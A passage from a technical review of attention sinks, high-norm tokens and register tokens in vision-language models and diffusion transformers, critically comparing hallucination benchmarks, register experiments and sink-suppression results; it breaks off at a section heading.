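ACG also lowered CHAIR-s under both limits, to 21.0 and 16.8, so it does more than shorten captions. But its benefit was 35 points under the longer limit and only 8 under the shorter one. The effect of changing its strength, γ, shows how length can mislead:

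| ACG strength | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.4 | 12.8 | 77.8 | 91.6 |
| 1.9 | 36.4 | 8.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| 2.4 (chosen setting) | 21.0 | 4.8 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| 2.8 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 60.4 | 42.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

From 2.4 to 2.8, CHAIR-s fell by more than half while CHAIR-i did not change. The model mentioned fewer objects but was no more accurate about each one. The improvement between 1.0 and 1.9 was real, since CHAIR-i fell and F1 rose. PAI's results at α = 0.6 resemble the lower rows of this table.

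### Shifts between yes and no

POPE has a similar weakness, because a method can raise the score by making the model more or less willing to answer "yes". Half the questions are about objects that are present, so the share of "yes" answers equals recall divided by twice the precision. On the adversarial questions, ACG lowered this share in LLaVA-1.5 from about 60% to 47%, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. On the random questions, where the model had not been answering "yes" too often, the share fell from 50% to 42% and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.3%. Recall fell from 89% to 80% on both sets. A general shift towards "no" would produce this pattern, because it raises accuracy where the model says "yes" too often and lowers it elsewhere.

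MHSA instead shifts answers toward "yes". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of "yes" answers rose from 40.9% to 50.5% and recall rose from 77.6% to 93.4%, while precision fell from 95.3% to 92.5%. On 3,000 questions, that is about 58 false "yes" answers before and 113 after, so the number of hallucinated objects nearly doubled even though the F1 score rose by more than 7 points. The model got better at recognising objects that were present, which is useful but isn't a reduction in hallucination as POPE defines it.

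F1 or accuracy alone doesn't show whether a method changed how often the model answers "yes". Tang and colleagues report only F1 for VisFlow on POPE, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from such a change.

### Baselines and settings

Papers report very different scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5. On adversarial POPE, its developers reported an F1 of 84.2, Jo and colleagues 81.0, and Tang and colleagues 73.5. With VisFlow, the model scores 84.4, about the same as its developers reported without it. Differences in prompts or in the version of the test may explain the gap. Chen, Lyu and colleagues, for example, check generated captions for the POPE objects instead of asking the model about them. Still, a method has more room to improve on a low baseline.

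Jo and colleagues report two different baselines for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5. In their main comparison, the model has a CHAIR-i of 18.3 and an F1 of 70.6. In a separate experiment that adds noise to the images, it scores 12.1 and 77.6 on the images without noise. ACG's F1 of 74.4 is better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

The way the model picks each word also affects how much it hallucinates. In Liu, Zheng and Chen's tests, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-s of 46.6 when it always took the most likely word and 58.2 when it sampled at random from the likelier ones. Visual contrastive decoding lowered the sampling score by 6.4 points to 51.8, which is still worse than the unmodified model's score without sampling. The same criticism applies to any attention method tested only against a sampling baseline.

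Some developers also tuned their settings on the test itself. Jo and colleagues chose ACG's strength based on its CHAIR results and note that PAI's developers did the same. VisFlow uses different settings for POPE and CHAIR. Zhu and colleagues instead chose β on separate validation questions, and a single value of 0.3 still gave gains on average in all four of their main models.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Every CHAIR-s score that Tang and colleagues report is a whole number, which suggests that they used about 100 captions. If so, the standard error near a score of 20 is about 4 points, and VisFlow's improvement from 20 to 15 means about five fewer captions with hallucinated objects.

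### Results from other groups

Researchers usually rerun someone else's method to compare it with their own, so they have little reason to tune it well. A poor result is therefore only weak evidence against the method, while a good result is fairly strong evidence for it.

PAI's effect on captions passes this test. Jo and colleagues ran its official code on LLaVA-1.5 and found that CHAIR-s fell from 56.2 to 25.6 with the longer limit and from 25.2 to 13.8 with the shorter one, while object F1 rose in both cases. Its effect on POPE is less consistent. Jo and colleagues found that average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but Tang and colleagues, using only PAI's attention edit, found F1 gains of more than 4 points on all three question sets.

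VAR has done worse. Tang and colleagues found that it raised F1 on POPE by 0.4, 0.9 and less than 0.1 points, and two other groups found no improvement on CHAIR or on a set of general benchmarks. Another method, VISTA, shifts the model's hidden states instead of editing attention. Jo and colleagues searched for new settings for VISTA because, they say, earlier reports found that the official ones do not reproduce the published results.

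Zhu and colleagues tested ACG on questions about whether objects and their attributes are present. It raised average accuracy by 3.4 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4.3 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 4.8 in BakLLaVA. They chose ACG's strength on separate validation data, so these results are better evidence than most of the original ones.

The gains from attention editing do not all appear to be artefacts. PAI lowered CHAIR-s in all nine combinations of three models and three decoding methods. With captions of up to 512 tokens, ACG lowered CHAIR-i from 8.1 to 5.4 in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model and from 8.3 to 5.5 in the larger one. Object F1 rose in both, so shorter, more cautious captions can't easily explain the improvement.

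### Do the gains come from the sinks?

PAI and ACG, the methods with the best-supported gains, increase the influence of the whole image. Chan and colleagues' objection applies to both: even if boosting the image improves results, that does not show that the errors came from too little attention to the image, let alone from visual sinks.

VisFlow's ablation also suggests that moving attention off sinks contributes little to reducing hallucination. CHAIR-s was 16 without any edit to image tokens and 15 with the full method. Switching off four early-layer heads that attend mainly to text also gave 15, although the captions mentioned fewer real objects. Switching off four random heads left CHAIR-s at 20. Reducing the influence of earlier text therefore achieved nearly all of the reduction in CHAIR-s, within the error of such a small sample.

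A method can also work for reasons other than those its developers propose. Zhu and colleagues replaced the attention edits inside ACG and another method, GIFT, with edits along the text sink's key. The original ACG compares the model's normal output with its output when the image is masked, while the new version compares the normal output with the output from edited keys. Average accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 75.6% without either version, 79.0% with the original ACG and 79.9% with the new one. Since quite different edits give similar gains, a gain is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

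These experiments lack a control that moves the same amount of attention from randomly chosen image tokens. AID's random mask isn't matched for the amount of image information it removes. Zhu and colleagues tried SHRINK with random directions in place of the text sink's key, and accuracy hardly changed. But a random direction accounts on average for less than 1% of the squared length of a 128-dimensional key, so that edit moves little attention. Their test with the average query direction is more informative. That direction attracts attention more strongly than the text sink's, yet shrinking it raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the text sink's direction. So the benefit depends on which direction is shrunk, and the amount of attention moved predicts it poorly. In Gemma-3-4B, SHRINK took about as much attention from the text sink as in LLaVA-OneVision-7B,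 but the gain was much smaller.

For visual sinks, the closest to a clean test is still the forced redistribution experiment in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which did not improve accuracy and did not measure hallucination. Researchers could measure hallucination with little compute by running VisFlow on both POPE and CHAIR with *k* fixed and δ set to 0.4, 1 and 20 in turn, using a matched group of ordinary image tokens as the control.

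## Whether diffusion transformers have high-norm tokens

High-norm tokens in vision transformers sit on patches that the model can spare, usually plain background. A DiT has similar blocks and the same two-way attention, but it must produce every patch of the image, including the background, so it may have none to spare. In May 2026, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) reported that DiTs have no lasting high-norm patch tokens, while *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Xiaoyu Wu, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that they do, in the middle layers. Both papers found that adding register tokens usually improves the images.

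### Nearly uniform patches

Starodubcev and colleagues worked mainly with DiTs that generate pixels directly instead of a compressed latent, which they call pDiTs. They trained three sizes, from 131 to 953 million parameters, on the ImageNet photo collection. Each image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes 256 patch tokens of 16 × 16 pixels. They plotted the norm of every token at every layer. All patches had nearly the same norm in pDiTs of every size and in two kinds of latent-space model, whereas a few patches in DINOv2 had far higher norms than the rest.

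Registers improved pDiT even though it has no outliers for them to absorb. After 200 epochs (passes through the training images), the base model had an FID of 7.39 without registers and 5.30 with them. The gap narrowed with longer training, to 4.80 without registers and 3.80 with them after 600 epochs, so part of the benefit is faster learning. Some of the registers also developed very high norms. The growth came mainly from the feed-forward networks, one of which raised register norms by up to 499 times. Feed-forward networks also produce the massive activations in language models.

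The researchers attribute this to the loss, the error that training minimises. Each patch token in a DiT must become a prediction for its own square of the image, and every prediction counts in the loss. If other information replaced a patch token's content, the error in that square would increase. Registers produce no prediction, so they can take on extreme values without increasing the loss.

This argument predicts that patches have no outliers at the end of the network, but it doesn't rule them out earlier. The loss depends only on the final block's output, so a patch could have a very large value halfway through the network if later layers cancelled it.

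### What registers do in a pDiT

To find out what the registers hold, Starodubcev and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the image's class from single registers after the fifth of 12 blocks. Some registers gave an accuracy of about 0.9 and others about 0.4, but those with the highest norms gave only about 0.02. The global information in a pDiT is in registers with moderate norms. In DINOv2, by contrast, Darcet and colleagues had found that high-norm patches hold more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do.

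The accuracy of 0.9 calls for some caution because these models also receive the class label through adaptive layer normalisation, which acts on registers as well as patches. If the label was present during the test, the probe could have detected that label rather than information the register had taken from the image. The attention maps are some evidence against this, since different registers attended to different parts of a scene, such as a bird, its beak or the branch it sat on.

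Registers also lowered the norms of nearly all patch tokens, which they do not do in DINOv2, and made the features of neighbouring patches more alike. This smoothing was strongest at high noise levels, when the model settles the main content of the image. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that without registers, patches in a pixel-space model have to carry both fine detail and information about the whole scene, and that registers take over some of the scene information. They say they do not have a full explanation of why registers help.

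Registers in DINOv2 also differ from high-norm patches in what they represent. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that the features of registers group by meaning, while those of high-norm patches group by structure and texture. Disrupting the features of registers also damaged the model's representations more than disrupting those of high-norm patches.

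The effect of registers in pDiTs depends heavily on where they are added. After 120 epochs, the base model had an FID of 11.1 without registers, 6.45 with 32 registers added at block 4, and 11.9 with 32 present from the start. The researchers suggest that early layers don't yet contain meaningful content for registers to collect, so registers there fill up with uninformative signals and pass them on.

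### Outliers in the encoder and the generator

Wu and colleagues mainly studied pipelines built on a representation autoencoder (RAE), which replaces the usual latent with the features of a pretrained vision encoder. The DiT learns to generate these features, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Because the encoder is a vision transformer, its features can contain high-norm tokens before the DiT processes them.

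The encoder SigLIP2-B had severe outliers in its last few layers, strongest in the second to last. The DiT trained on its features also had outliers, but in the middle layers, and they were weaker when the input was noisier. smallAI's *DSR*, the model card for the released generators, reports that the largest patch norm in blocks 14 to 24 of 28 is about 20 times the median, and that the outliers are at the same positions in every sample.

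Wu and colleagues suggest that the DiT amplifies the encoder's anomalies. The noise pattern fits this, since heavy noise hides the encoder's output. However, some outliers remained in the DiT after the researchers cleaned up the encoder, so the DiT also creates its own. Their fixed positions suggest that they depend partly on a patch's location, not only on its content.

To test whether a few patches with extreme errors were spoiling the training, the researchers left high-norm patches out of the loss. If $z_i$ is the encoder's clean feature vector for patch *i*, $v_i$ is the training target and $\hat{v}_i$ the prediction, the masked loss is

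$$L = \frac{\sum_i m_i \, \lVert \hat{v}_i - v_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert z_i \rVert \le 100 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

FID rose slightly, from 5.89 to 6.06. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme values are a symptom of damaged local information. On this view, a high-norm patch no longer carries information about its own part of the image, and ignoring its error cannot restore that information. They also cite earlier work in which the spatial structure of features mattered more for generation than global content did, and in which outliers harmed tasks that need accurate patches, such as segmentation.

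The masking test has two weaknesses. It removed only 0.1% of the tokens, or about one patch in every four images, so even a successful remedy might not have changed FID much. It also selects patches by their norm in the encoder, so patches that become outliers only inside the DiT still count in the loss. A more direct test would use probes to compare how much information the DiT's outlier tokens and their neighbours contain about their own image patches.

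### Dual-Stage Registers

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Stage Registers (DSR), adds registers to both the encoder and the DiT. For the encoder, they use a version trained with registers if one exists. Otherwise, they add a register without retraining, using Jiang and colleagues' method. A larger SigLIP2 encoder had two separate groups of outliers, and a single pass removed only one, so Wu and colleagues applied the method twice. The DiT receives 36 learned registers at block 8, which adds about 10% to the computation.

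With SigLIP2-B, DSR lowered FID from 5.89 to 4.58. Nearly all of this came from the encoder:

| Where the registers are | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5.89 | 156.5 |
| DiT only | 5.33 | 166.2 |
| Encoder only | 4.63 | 177.2 |
| Both | 4.58 | 166.0 |

The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes. Once the encoder was repaired, adding registers to the DiT improved FID by only 0.05 and lowered the Inception Score by 11 points. The case for repairing the encoder is therefore much stronger than for repairing the DiT, at least in this pipeline.

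The large effect of the encoder registers fits the idea that local information was damaged, but does not prove it. The registers both remove the extreme values and restore the patches, and either change could have made the features easier to generate. The choice of decoder can also change the FID about as much as the registers do. The results in the table use a decoder trained for the original encoder. When the researchers retrained it for the altered encoder, reconstruction improved, but the FID of generated images was between 5.28 and 6.00, depending on the noise setting.

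DSR also lowered FID from 20.36 to 9.81 in a smaller DiT, and raised the GenEval score from 42.6 to 46.6 in a text-to-image model trained on 24.7 million synthetic images.

### How far the two results conflict

The two groups agree about registers in pixel space and broadly agree about them for the latents of a variational autoencoder (VAE), the usual kind of compressed latent, but they disagree about them for encoder features. The table shows FID without and with registers in the DiT. The results from Starodubcev and colleagues are for base-size models, first with the usual architecture for each input and then with pDiT for every input.

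| What the DiT generates | Starodubcev, usual architectures | Starodubcev, same architecture | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 → 5.30 | 7.39 → 5.30 | 30.34 → 23.14 |
| VAE latents | 10.40 → 9.40 | 7.20 → 7.17 | 16.05 → 14.47 |
| DINOv2 features | 6.58 → 7.48 | 9.40 → 10.12 | 4.11 → 3.92 |
| SigLIP2-B features | not tested | not tested | 5.89 → 5.33 |

Architecture probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Starodubcev and colleagues used a DiT with an extra prediction head for DINOv2 features, and Wu and colleagues' model lacks that head. But registers did about as much harm when Starodubcev and colleagues switched to pDiT.

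The training targets also differ. With a noisy input $z_t = t z_0 + (1-t)\epsilon$, the original RAE method trains the network to output the velocity $v = z_0 - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the clean features. Wu and colleagues' network outputs an estimate $\hat{z}_0$ of the clean features instead, which they convert to a velocity:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\hat{z}_0 - z_t}{1-t}, \qquad \lVert \hat{v} - v \rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat{z}_0 - z_0 \rVert^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

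A network that outputs the velocity must retain information about each patch's noise up to the last layer, while one that outputs clean features can discard it. Discarding it could free capacity in the patches and change how registers are useful. However, pDiTs also predict clean images, so if Starodubcev and colleagues kept this target when they trained a pDiT on DINOv2 features, the target can't explain the harm they found.

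Register placement probably matters less. Starodubcev and colleagues add 32 registers at block 4, a third of the way through their base model, and Wu and colleagues add 36 at block 8 of 28. In Wu and colleagues' model, registers improved FID from 5.89 to between 5.33 and 5.68, whichever block they started at, but in the pDiTs, registers present from the first block gave no benefit.

The disagreement is also smaller than the reported gains suggest. Wu and colleagues report that registers improve the DINOv2 score by 0.19 from a baseline of 4.11, but a model with the same description scores 3.95 elsewhere in their paper, which would reduce the gain to 0.03. With SigLIP2-B, registers in the DiT clearly helped only while the encoder still had outliers. For clean encoder features, then, one group found a moderate loss and the other almost no effect. Starodubcev and colleagues argue that such features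 are already smooth, so registers have little to improve, which would explain the lack of a benefit but not a loss. Starodubcev and colleagues also trained their larger RAE model with batches of 256 images instead of the usual 1,024, and neither group reports repeated runs of these comparisons.

The groups used different standards to judge whether outliers exist. Wu and colleagues count a token as an outlier if its norm is more than twice the median. Starodubcev and colleagues set no threshold and compare their plots with those of DINOv2, so a patch at two or three times the median could pass as nearly uniform. A patch at 20 times the median would be obvious in such plots, but that figure comes from a DiT trained on SigLIP2-B features, which Starodubcev and colleagues did not test. Their RAE models use DINOv2, and Wu and colleagues found that a DINOv2 encoder with trained registers leads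 to far fewer high-norm tokens in the DiT. Both sets of observations could therefore be correct.

Measuring the ratio of the largest to the median patch norm in each block of both groups' models would show how much of the disagreement remains. A pDiT without registers would be the most useful model to measure, because it has no encoder that could introduce outliers.

### Temporary outliers in text-to-image models

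Starodubcev and colleagues also examined five large text-to-image models, where their findings were closer to those of Wu and colleagues. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, the high-norm tokens were all text tokens, and the image patches had nearly uniform norms. Some image patches in FLUX also became outliers, as did a single patch in PixArt-α, at block 16, but in both models these patches returned to ordinary norms in later layers.

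The argument from the loss predicts this if it is applied only to the end of the network. The pattern also resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that outliers peak in the middle layers of a DiT. In PixArt-α, text enters through cross-attention, so the sequence contains only image patches. If the model requires a token with extreme values, that token has to be a patch. But the pDiTs without registers also have only patches in their sequences, and they have no such outliers, so not every diffusion transformer requires such a token.

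Jamal, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the same model families in a workshop paper, *Diffusion Transformers Use Sink Registers*. According to Su and colleagues, the study showed high-norm tokens that attract attention in the central layers of Flux-Schnell and PixArt-Sigma. These tokens held information about the whole scene, and removing them had little effect on the images. The results support Wu and colleagues' view that outliers exist, and the location of the outliers fits both groups' observations.

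The papers describe these tokens as containing either a summary of the scene or damaged local information. Both descriptions can apply to one patch, as they do in DINOv2, but nobody has yet tested for both in the same DiT outliers.

### Class and text tokens as registers

To act as a register, a token only needs to be one that the patch tokens can attend to and that has no image patch of its own to predict. Many DiTs already contain such tokens under other names. JiT, the pixel-space model on which the pDiTs are based, adds copies of the class embedding to the sequence, a technique called in-context conditioning. JiT also receives the class through adaptive layer normalisation, so these tokens initially add no new information and are free for other uses.

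Starodubcev and colleagues found that they behave much like registers. Some develop very high norms, and others hold broad information about the image that goes beyond its class. Both groups compared blank registers with class tokens, again by FID:

| Model | Neither | Registers | Class tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pDiT, 200 epochs (Starodubcev) | 7.39 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
| Base pDiT, 600 epochs (Starodubcev) | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
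| Largest pDiT, 200 epochs (Starodubcev) | 3.52 | 2.69 | 2.38 |
| JiT-H, pixels (Wu) | 30.34 | 23.14 | 15.51 |
| SiT-XL, VAE latents (Wu) | 16.05 | 14.47 | 14.31 |
| DiT-XL, SigLIP2-B features (Wu) | 5.89 | 5.33 | 5.79 |

In the pDiTs, blank registers achieve 73% to 92% of the improvement that class tokens bring, so most of the benefit of in-context conditioning in these models seems to come from having extra tokens. The evidence from Wu and colleagues' pixel-space model is less clear, because blank registers achieve only about half of the improvement. That model scores far worse than a pDiT of the same size, probably because of shorter training or sampling without guidance, and class information may help more at that stage. With SigLIP2-B features, blank registers work better than class tokens.

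In text-to-image models, text tokens can serve as registers because the loss covers only the image. The high-norm text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and similar models are consistent with this. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes a related claim about the fixed template text around a prompt. If existing tokens already serve as registers, adding more should help little. Binglei Li, Mengping Yang and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, where several register set-ups preserved or modestly improved image quality.

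### Register Guidance

Starodubcev and colleagues noticed that a model with registers and one without produce similar pictures, but that objects are more coherent with registers. Their method, Register Guidance, exaggerates this difference. At each denoising step, the same model makes one prediction with its registers, $v_r$, and one without them, $v_{nr}$. The step then uses

$$v = v_{nr} + w \, (v_r - v_{nr})$$

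Setting *w* = 1 gives the normal prediction, and a larger *w* moves the result further from the prediction made without registers. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique, does the same with predictions made with and without the class label. The two can be combined, which requires running the network three times per step instead of two.

Register Guidance requires a model that can also work without registers, so Starodubcev and colleagues dropped the registers, which here are class tokens, from a small share of training batches. The base JiT model then reached an FID of 3.71 with classifier-free guidance, 3.46 with Register Guidance and 3.32 with both. When registers were never dropped in training, Register Guidance alone gave an FID of 13.13.

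They also adapted released JiT models with 50 further epochs of training. The combination improved FID from 3.66 to 2.96 in the base model and from 1.86 to 1.80 in a model with 953 million parameters. Part of the base model's gain came from the longer training, since 50 ordinary epochs with classifier-free guidance alone lowered its FID to 3.38. The Inception Score worsened in both models, falling from 275 to 251 in the base model and from 303 to 270 in the larger one.

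Zhou, Geng and Guo (2026), in *JVT*, tried registers in a pixel-space video model. They measured quality by the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID. On UCF-101, a set of human action clips, FVD was 136.5 without registers and 137.9 with them, so registers alone did not help. Register Guidance lowered it to 129.2, although the researchers had never dropped registers in training. Adding the class or the noise level to the registers gave no clear benefit.

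These differences are small, since doubling the number of sampling steps moved the score of the model without registers from 136.5 to 145.2. For UCF-101 clips generated without a class label, FVD fell from 413.5 without registers to 215.9 with Register Guidance. On three other video collections, Register Guidance made little difference or slightly worsened the score. Registers therefore do not reliably produce the large gains in video that they produce in pixel-space image models.

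## Whether image generation depends on attention sinks

A token with a high norm does not necessarily receive much attention, so finding high-norm tokens in DiTs does not show that these models have attention sinks or need them. Several groups tested whether generation depends on sinks by removing them during generation. Their results look contradictory, largely because some removed single token positions, others removed whole attention heads, and others removed a whole type of token such as padding.

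### Where the sinks lie

Binglei Li and colleagues examined two DiTs, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and an autoregressive image generator, Infinity-2B. Infinity-2B uses causal attention and builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, starting with a single token that represents the whole image. For each attention head, the researchers ranked positions by the attention they received and counted those that received more than 10 times the average (100 times for Infinity-2B) as sinks.

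| Model | Position | What is there | Strongest sink | Among the five strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0 | First text token | 0.32% of heads | 0.56% |
| FLUX.1 | 7 | Text | 12.95% | 32.26% |
| FLUX.1 | 511 | Last text position | 6.05% | 23.06% |
| FLUX.1 | 4544 | Bottom-left patch | 3.04% | 18.33% |
| Z-Image | 0 | Top-left patch | 0.47% | 0.65% |
| Z-Image | 4096 | First text position | 10.89% | 21.31% |
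| Z-Image | 4109 | Text | 11.62% | 32.49% |
| Infinity-2B | 0 | Token for the whole image | 37.52% | 100% |

The first position matters greatly in the causal model and hardly at all in the two DiTs. Fangzheng Wu and Brian Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found the same in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), where the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.2% of the time. These results support Xiao and colleagues' view that the causal mask produces first-token sinks. Diffusion language models also use two-way attention, and *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* reports that their sinks move during generation, which is consistent with this view.

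The contrast is not a clean test of the mask's effect, because Infinity-2B differs from the DiTs in many other ways. For example, its first token describes the whole picture, so it is useful for later tokens to attend to it. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) also found that two video DiTs with two-way attention, Mochi and HunyuanVideo, concentrate their attention to the text on the first text token. In the paper's example, Mochi made a very similar video when the features of all the other text tokens were removed, so the first token probably holds a summary of the prompt. A causal mask may make first-token sinks more likely, but a model can concentrate attention on the first token without one. Training the same image model with and without the mask would isolate its effect.

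In each of the three models that Binglei Li and colleagues studied, only 3% to 5% of heads are dominated by a sink. These are nearly the same heads for GenEval's short prompts as for the long prompts of DPG-Bench, another test of how well images match their prompts (the correlation is above 0.98). The position of a head's strongest sink is less stable, especially with long prompts. In FLUX.1, it varied widely between prompts for 6.8% of heads on GenEval and 92.2% on DPG-Bench. In Z-Image, the shares were 2.7% and 49.4%.

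One explanation is that sinks follow a type of token rather than a fixed position. GenEval prompts are about eight tokens long, so many of them end near position 7 in FLUX.1. Longer prompts of varying length end at different positions. Position 511 is the last of 512 text positions, so for nearly any prompt in either benchmark it holds padding, the filler that brings every prompt to the same length.

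Sinks also move during generation. The strongest sink stays in place between consecutive denoising steps 79% of the time in FLUX.1 and 76% in Z-Image, but less often over a whole stage of generation. As generation proceeds, the share of sinks that are image patches rises from 41% to 50% in FLUX.1 and from 7% to 13% in Z-Image.

### Suppressing the most-attended tokens

Because sinks move, Wu and Summa identified them separately for each head and denoising step in SD3, choosing the tokens that received the most attention averaged over all queries. The strongest sinks were in layer 12, where the top token received about 9.5% of the attention, at least 400 times an even share. In a separate check of 48,000 cases, all but one of the sinks were text tokens.

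They used two kinds of edit. The first acts on scores. Adding ln η to the logit of a sink *s* multiplies its weight by η before softmax rescales all the weights, so every other token *j* gets

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - (1-\eta)\, a_{is}}$$

With η = 0 the sink gets nothing. If it held 10% of the attention, all other weights grow by about 11%. The second kind of edit leaves the weights alone and replaces the sink's value vector $v_s$ with another vector $v'$, such as zero or the average value:

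$$o'_i = o_i + a_{is}\,(v' - v_s)$$

The score edit tests whether the model depends on attending to the sink, and the value edit tests whether it depends on the sink's value vector.

In their main experiment, Wu and Summa generated images from 553 GenEval prompts with and without the score edit, using the same random seed for both versions. They used LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, to measure how much each image changed.

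| Tokens removed | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token per head, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top token per head, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five tokens per head, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

The 95% interval for the first CLIP-T result runs from −0.0017 to +0.0007, so the edit had no detectable effect on how well images matched their prompts, but the images changed noticeably. In a second experiment with 64 prompts, the researchers masked the same token in all heads of layer 12. Masking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 from masking a random token. Masking five tokens gave 0.436 for the top sinks and 0.104 for random tokens.

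Wu and Summa conclude that sinks carry information about how the image develops but are not needed for its meaning. The random control doesn't fully support the first claim, because it masks the same number of tokens but removes far less attention. An average token in SD3 receives only about 0.02% of the attention. Masking sinks removes hundreds of times more, which would probably change the picture more even if sinks carried no special information. A fairer control would mask enough ordinary tokens to remove the same amount of attention.

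The second half depends on what the scores can detect. CLIP-T can miss a wrong count or two swapped colours, and Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not its object detector. However, they also checked the images with a model that answers questions about them, and the score changed by only +0.0001, which makes a large loss of meaning unlikely.

A change in style or variety could still go unnoticed. FID between the original and edited images was 432 for the mildest edit and over 990 for the other two, compared with 115 when only the random seed changed and 331 when the sampler changed. A new seed changes every picture but not the kind of picture the model makes, so the edit seems to have done more than swap one typical image for another. The shifts are up to three times as large as the shift from changing the sampler, though Wu and Summa describe them as similar. When they masked 10 or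 50 sinks, HPS-v2 also fell by 0.005 and 0.020 more than when they masked random tokens.

The edits cover at most three layers, and the other layers can still pass on information from the same tokens. The value edits are weaker evidence than the score edits. Wu and Summa report that the value edits had no effect across 32 prompts, but the check they give for these sweeps is for position 0, which is almost never the strongest sink.

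Binglei Li and colleagues did use GenEval's detector. When they removed positions 7, 511 and 4544 from FLUX.1 throughout generation, its GenEval score fell from 67.1 to 64.8, but its DPG-Bench score rose from 83.7 to 84.2. Removing them only in the first or second half of the steps lowered GenEval by about the same amount. With 553 prompts, a two-point drop could be partly noise, but CLIP-T might not detect this kind of damage.

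In Infinity-2B, removing the first token throughout generation cut the GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, while removing it only from the fourth stage onwards left the score at 62.9. At the start, this token is the only part of the image that exists, so removing it takes away content that everything later builds on. The large drop is therefore poor evidence that the model needs a sink.

### Template and padding tokens

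Many recent generators wrap the prompt in a chat template of fixed instructions and markers, then encode it with a language model. Qwen-Image discards the template tokens before the prompt but passes the five after it to the DiT. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Maohua Li, Qirui Li and colleagues (2026) found that on GenEval prompts these five tokens receive 19% of the image tokens' attention, while the prompt tokens receive 4.6%. On the longer DPG-Bench prompts, the prompt tokens receive more in total, but each template token still gets about seven times as much as each prompt token.

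The pattern recurs in other models. In FLUX.2, 33 template tokens receive 22% of the image tokens' attention, while the prompt receives 1.6%. The strongest sink is often the ordinary word "that" in the fixed instruction, so a sink doesn't have to be a special marker.

The researchers then tested what template tokens contain when they enter the DiT. They replaced one prompt's template tokens with another's, and the object in the image stayed the same. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used this average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new and original images was 0.99. A few images lost the requested object, but stronger guidance towards the prompt mostly restored it. Template tokens therefore carry very little information about the prompt into the DiT.

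Inside the DiT they seem to acquire some. For the prompt "An apple", the researchers blocked template tokens from attending to the prompt, and the apple remained. When they blocked template tokens from attending to the image instead, the apple disappeared once the block covered the first two layers. They infer an indirect route:

1. In the first layer, image tokens take the identity of the object from the prompt.
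2. In the second layer, template tokens take it from the image tokens.
3. In later layers, image tokens read it back from the template tokens, which act as registers.

The blocking test can't fully establish this, because a template token that cannot attend to the image must put all its attention on text, which never happened in training. Image tokens may then read a corrupted vector from it, which could ruin the picture even if the template token never stored the apple.

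In another test, the researchers generated an apple and a banana separately, then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one head at a time. This produced a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads when they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, but not when they started with those that attend most to it. However, the copies included the image tokens' queries, keys and values, which could have produced the banana.

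A further experiment suggests that it did. Copying only the template tokens' queries, keys and values disrupted the apple early but never produced a banana. When only the prompt tokens' queries, keys and values were copied, the apple stayed almost unchanged until the copying covered nearly all layers. Maohua Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also carry part of the object's identity.

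The sinks also have a limited role because the model seems to determine the object before the template tokens become strong sinks. Copying 89 heads in the first ten layers was enough to change the object, while copying 96 heads in the next forty left it almost the same. Attention to template tokens reaches half its later level at layer 11 and peaks around layer 20. The sinks may help preserve the object in later layers. The evidence comes mostly from a few pairs of prompts and a single denoising step.

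*Padding Tone* (2025) found a similar role for padding. The researchers replaced padding tokens with "clean" ones, taken from an input made up only of padding, before every attention block and at every denoising step. This showed that padding in SD3 and FLUX carries meaningful information during generation, even though the text encoder puts none there. Stable Diffusion XL ignores its padding. Its image tokens attend to the text through cross-attention, which never updates the text tokens, so the diffusion model can't store information in them.

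Padding and template tokens, like the class tokens in JiT, can serve as registers because they don't have to produce a patch of the image. This helps reconcile the results, because removing three positions from FLUX.1, or the top token per head in one layer of SD3, leaves many other tokens of the same type that can serve the same function. A model can therefore rely on these tokens as a group even if it doesn't need any particular one.

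### Removing heads that attend to sinks

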